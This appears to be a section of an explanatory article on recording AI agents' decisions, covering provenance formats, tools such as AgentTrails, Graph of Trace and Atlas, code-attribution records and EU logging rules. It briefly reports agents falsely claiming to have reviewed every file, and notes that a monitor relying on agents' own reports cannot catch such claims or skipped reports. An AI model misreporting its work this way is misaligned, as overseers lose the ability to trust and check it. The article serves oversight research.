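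The non-resident price of $16 does not appear in this graph because PROV describes what happened, and that price played no part in the total. PROV's "alternate" relation would not help, since it links two descriptions of the same thing, such as two versions of a web page. A better solution is to use roles, which PROV leaves each application to define. The application could record that choosing the prices used both child prices, one in the role of "chosen option" and the other as "option not chosen". But a person or program would first have to notice that there was an option.

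### Prompts, model calls and tool calls

In the table, "choosing the prices" is a single activity, although it probably involved a model reading the page and writing a reply. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover what happens inside such a step. It adds the AI agent as a special kind of PROV agent, along with two activities, running a tool and calling a model. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model, and generates a response. The model's record includes its name, provider and settings. The relation *wasInformedBy* links a tool run to the model call it relied on.

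While the agent works, the software saves each tool's inputs and outputs, using a one-line marker that a developer adds to the tool. It also saves every prompt and response, using a wrapper that the developer puts around the model. These records go into the same graph as the records of ordinary programs.

The researchers designed the system with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. As the printer builds a part layer by layer, a physics model predicts what different control settings would do, and another program scores the predictions. An agent using GPT-4o then picks a setting. Its decision for one layer becomes an input to its decision for the next, so an early mistake can affect the whole part. An engineer who finds a strange decision at layer 2 can use the graph to look up the scores and the prompt behind it, then trace forward to the later decisions it affected.

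Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They did not test whether engineers found faults faster or more often. When a user asks for the reasoning behind a decision, the system retrieves what the model wrote, which may not accurately describe how the model reached the decision.

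### From a log to a decision history

Provenance records do not usually mark which steps were choices. Getting from a log to a decision history takes several steps, which might go like this in the teacher's case:

1. Capture the events. The software saves the teacher's request, every prompt and response, and every tool call with the text it returned.
2. Bring them to one format. A program converts the entries from the browser, the calculator and the model into the same kinds of record.
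3. Identify the decision points. The ticket page listed two prices for a child, and only one of them went into the total.
4. Attach options and reasons. The options were $10 for residents and $16 for non-residents. If the recorded reasoning contains "assume the children are residents", that goes next to the choice. Otherwise the entry should state that the agent recorded no reason.
5. Link outputs to decisions. The total and the purchase both depended on the resident price. With the other price, the total would have been $920.
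6. Check the result against the log. The saved page should contain both prices, and the calculator entry should contain the $10.

Capturing events is easiest when developers prepare for it, as with PROV-AGENT. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, start instead from ordinary logs that already exist. Their prototype turns each tool call into an activity and its inputs and outputs into entities, then works out which calls relied on which earlier outputs. It first looks for exact evidence. Let *K*(*e*) be the identifying strings of an output *e*, such as its filename or web address, and let *refs*(*c*) be the strings that a later call *c* refers to. AgentTrails links the output to the call if

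*K*(*e*) ∩ *refs*(*c*) ≠ ∅,

meaning that the two sets have at least one string in common. If a search returned the address of the aquarium's ticket page and the browser then opened that address, the link is clear.

The price is harder to trace. The calculator's input might be "50 × 10", and the 10 probably came from the ticket page, but the number could also appear on another page as an opening time. AgentTrails stores such matches as candidates. A language model can then suggest changes to the graph, which the software accepts only if they refer to existing records and are consistent with the order of events. Users can still tell exact links, candidates and the model's changes apart, so they can see which parts of the graph are guesses.

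Nobody yet knows how often the guesses are right. Wu and colleagues marked 234 links in 10 logs by hand as a first test set, but they have not finished the evaluation and describe the early results only as promising.

In one of their examples, a physics task about a hypothetical hydrogen atom, the dependency graph shows several constants feeding into one intermediate value, which then feeds into two energy calculations and the final answer. A reader who doubts one of the constants can see everything that depends on it. In another example, a genetics task, the agent filtered two cancer datasets at a false discovery rate below 0.05 before combining them. The graph shows the filter and its threshold, but not that a stricter or looser threshold might also have been defensible.

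Comparing runs can help find such choices. AgentTrails groups similar steps from several runs of one task and draws them as a single graph, with larger nodes for steps that more runs share. Wu and colleagues used this to find detours in lower-scoring runs, but a point where runs diverge may also be a decision point. The method would miss a default used in every run, such as the trend regression that all 150 Claude agents fitted to the trading data.

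### Records that depend on the agent's reports

*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) records a research agent's work as a graph while the agent runs, which avoids the work of interpreting a raw log. The agent reports each finished subtask to a second model, the monitor, which turns the report into one or more nodes and decides which earlier nodes each one depends on. A separate program rejects nodes with missing parents or circular dependencies and adds the rest to a record that nobody can edit afterwards. Users watch the graph grow beside the chat and can click on a node to see its description and files.

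Five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology used the system on seven research tasks, most of them based on published studies or datasets. They judged 101 of the graph's 103 nodes and 120 of its 125 links to be correct. They rated the graph's usability 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.51 for reading the dialogue, logs and code. This comparison is rough, since the results table includes a baseline score of 0.8 on a scale that supposedly starts at 1.

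Some of the monitor's wrong links could mislead a reader. After a long run, it sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, which made independent experiments look like a sequence. It also failed to link some experiments to the final report that used them.

The bigger weakness is that the agent supplies the reports. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the graph becomes incomplete if the agent skips or delays them. The instructions also tell the agent not to record planning, debugging or exploratory work, during which it is most likely to consider and drop options. A false report could also become a node in the graph. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often claimed to have reviewed every file when they had not, and a monitor given only such a claim could not have detected that it was false. The experts' counts probably do not measure omissions, because the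 experts rated only the nodes and links in the graph.

The automatic checks in AgentTrails and Graph of Trace mostly cover form. They can reject a link to a step that does not exist, but not a plausible but false link. Checking the content requires comparing the history with the log in both directions. Looking up each step of the history in the log exposes invented steps, and searching the log for important events missing from the history exposes omissions. This comparison still depends on a complete log, and the log may not include the pages that an outside search service consulted.

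### Atlas and the paths not taken

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began *Atlas* with interviews, asking 12 researchers and research engineers what they wanted to know about finished runs. The participants used coding agents daily or almost daily, for jobs that took from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why.

Participants missed choices ranging from research directions to single lines of code. One saw an agent discard promising hypotheses without any visible reason. Another discovered by accident that an experiment had a fixed sample limit of 20 instead of 2,000. A third found that one faulty condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, and noticed only because they knew the field well enough to distrust the result. One engineer confirmed that an agent had followed the plan, but then found an error in how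 it had carried out the plan.

Such experiences affected how much work people delegated. One participant became less willing to delegate long tasks after unseen choices caused problems. Another, whose agent sometimes explained its options and reasons clearly, reported following its top recommendation 80% of the time.

Atlas displays a finished run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and the branches show directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. Clicking a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, how the step was meant to serve the goal and which files it produced. Users can also start from an output, such as a finding, and follow a link back to the turn that produced it. Separate views arrange the papers, hypotheses and experiments in layouts such as a list, timeline, table or graph.

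The appendix explains where the branches come from. During an unattended run, the agent works in cycles of five phases: exploring, choosing a direction, analysing, experimenting and reflecting. The prompts have it write a "Decision" section that starts with what it selected and labels options that remain open "Deferred" and those it has rejected for good "Ruled out". When the agent analyses results or runs an experiment, it must also name the exact items it focused on, because the tree uses that line to connect the turn to its sources.

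Because the agent writes these lines during the run, they are better evidence of what it was considering than alternatives that another model generates afterwards. But the prompts may also lead the agent to list options it would never have considered otherwise. In two of the five phases, the prompts call for two or three deferred options unless only one path is plausible. Runs in the later user study averaged 15.9 turns, or about three full cycles, which would require 12 to 18 deferred options. They averaged 22.2, so the instruction may account for most of them.

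The tree also contains only choices that the agent put into words. The sample limit of 20 would be missing if the agent hadn't thought it worth mentioning. Atlas lets the agent ask the user about a choice during a run if a reasonable person could choose differently and the choice has real consequences. The run pauses briefly, then continues with a default if nobody answers. However, the agent still has to recognise that there is a choice to make.

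### What the Atlas study measured

For the user study, 14 researchers each submitted two research questions from their own work. Atlas generated a run for each question. Each run took 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and findings. Participants then had about 20 minutes to review one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat and a file viewer. In both, they could read the full transcript and ask the agent questions.

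Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they could tell what the agent had chosen, why, and what it had left out. The median for this "decision transparency" was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. Three people found it easier to stay oriented in the standard workspace, and two of them said they were still learning how Atlas worked.

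The transcript in the standard workspace contained the same pursued, deferred and ruled-out paths as Atlas, but Suh and colleagues conclude that they were easier to find in Atlas. This fits with comments from several participants, who said the rejected paths had been hard to spot in the transcript. Eight participants also treated these paths as a list of ideas to return to.

Several features of the study favoured the tree. In the review tasks, participants had to mark moments when the agent had ruled something out and find a path it had declined to pursue, both of which the tree displays. Participants also had more to review in the standard workspace, an average of 190 items per run compared with 151 in Atlas, although this varied widely between participants. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the interfaces, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the results.

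Most importantly, the study measured people's ratings, not how many errors they found. The researchers planted no faults in the runs, and they state that their results do not show that people verify work more accurately with Atlas. People may feel well informed about a run's decisions and still miss a wrong one, just as the displays in the previous section made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

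In a later trial, six participants used Atlas in their own research for about a week. One had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Two others looked for the reasons behind certain branches and could not find them, so Suh and colleagues suggest recording the criteria for a decision as well as the decision itself.

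### Session records for code

Programmers already record their work in version control systems such as Git, which save each set of changes, called a commit, with its author and date. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed a line, but as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, it does not show whether a person, an AI or both made the change.

*Agent Trace* is a proposed format for recording where code came from. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published version 0.1.0 for comment in January 2026. Each record lists files and line ranges, and labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that led to the code. To check a line, a programmer uses `git blame` to find the commit, looks up the record for that commit, and opens the linked conversation. If the code has moved, a hash (a short fingerprint of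 the text) can help find it.

This would have helped with Sun and colleagues' scoring program, which passed its tests even though it also counted inexact matches. A programmer could have traced the line back to the conversation to find out whether the user had asked for looser matching or the agent had added it unprompted.

However, a record can follow the format and still contain very little information. The specification's minimal example has a version, an identifier, a time, a filename, a line range and the label "ai", but no model or link. Cursor leaves each tool's developers to decide where to store the records and how to handle merged or rewritten commits. The format does not cover code quality. When a record includes a link, it may lead to the tool provider's website, so someone reading the record years later could see the conversation only if the provider had kept it.

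Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, announced its support for the Agent Trace format on 29 January (*Agent Trace*, 2026), alongside Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's Jules and others. In April, the software consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams and put the format in its "Assess" category. According to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*, the format's sample software adds one record per edit to a file kept beside the code. Git AI, an open-source extension for Git, also links each AI-written line to the agent, model and transcript behind it.

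Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a broader format that records both the authorship of files and the session that produced them. Its entries can be messages, tool calls, reasoning or other events. Keeping these types separate helps readers distinguish what the agent did from what it wrote.

### What records cannot recover

An agent can make a choice without writing anything about it. If a line of code limits the sample to 20, a reader can see the limit but can't tell whether the agent considered 2,000, misread the instructions or forgot to undo a quick trial. Omissions from a report may leave even less evidence, because leaving out a sentence doesn't involve a tool call. In such cases, reconstruction can show that an option existed, but not why the agent didn't choose it.

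Users who find these gaps can ask a model why the agent chose as it did. AgentTrails includes an assistant that can explain selected branches, although Wu and colleagues keep its interpretations separate from the graph. An explanation added later can help a reader understand the graph, but it should carry a label with its date and author. Otherwise, someone who opens the history in a month may mistake it for a reason the agent recorded at the time.

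Repeating the run does not settle the question either. Wu and colleagues note that the same agent may call different tools or take a different route the next time. If the teacher ran the ticket task again and the agent asked where the children lived, this would show that the agent could recognise the choice, but not that it had done so the first time.

A rerun may also load a web page that has changed. If the aquarium raises its prices, the link in the log will open a page that no longer matches the total. PROV handles this by treating each version of a page as a separate entity, but someone still has to save the version the agent saw, including any filters and sort order. HANSEL reopens live pages, so it would also need saved copies for anyone to check an answer months later.

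Saving everything takes a lot of space, partly because the software resends the context to the model at each step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the last prompt contains 100,000 tokens, but all the prompts together contain 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million. Saving only what each step added avoids most of this repetition, but the record also needs to show when the software shortened or summarised earlier text.

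Full logs also put privacy at risk. The teacher's log might contain the school's payment details, and an agent with access to email could copy private messages into its log while looking for one date. A coding session may contain passwords or a customer's data, which anyone with access to the linked conversation could read. Removing such details protects people but can also remove the evidence for a decision. For example, if someone deletes the pupils' home addresses, nobody can later confirm from the log that the agent had the information it needed to choose the right ticket.

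The EU's AI Act will require some systems to keep logs. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the second to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that buys aquarium tickets would normally fall outside these rules. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor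 the system, but not of the options the system passed over.
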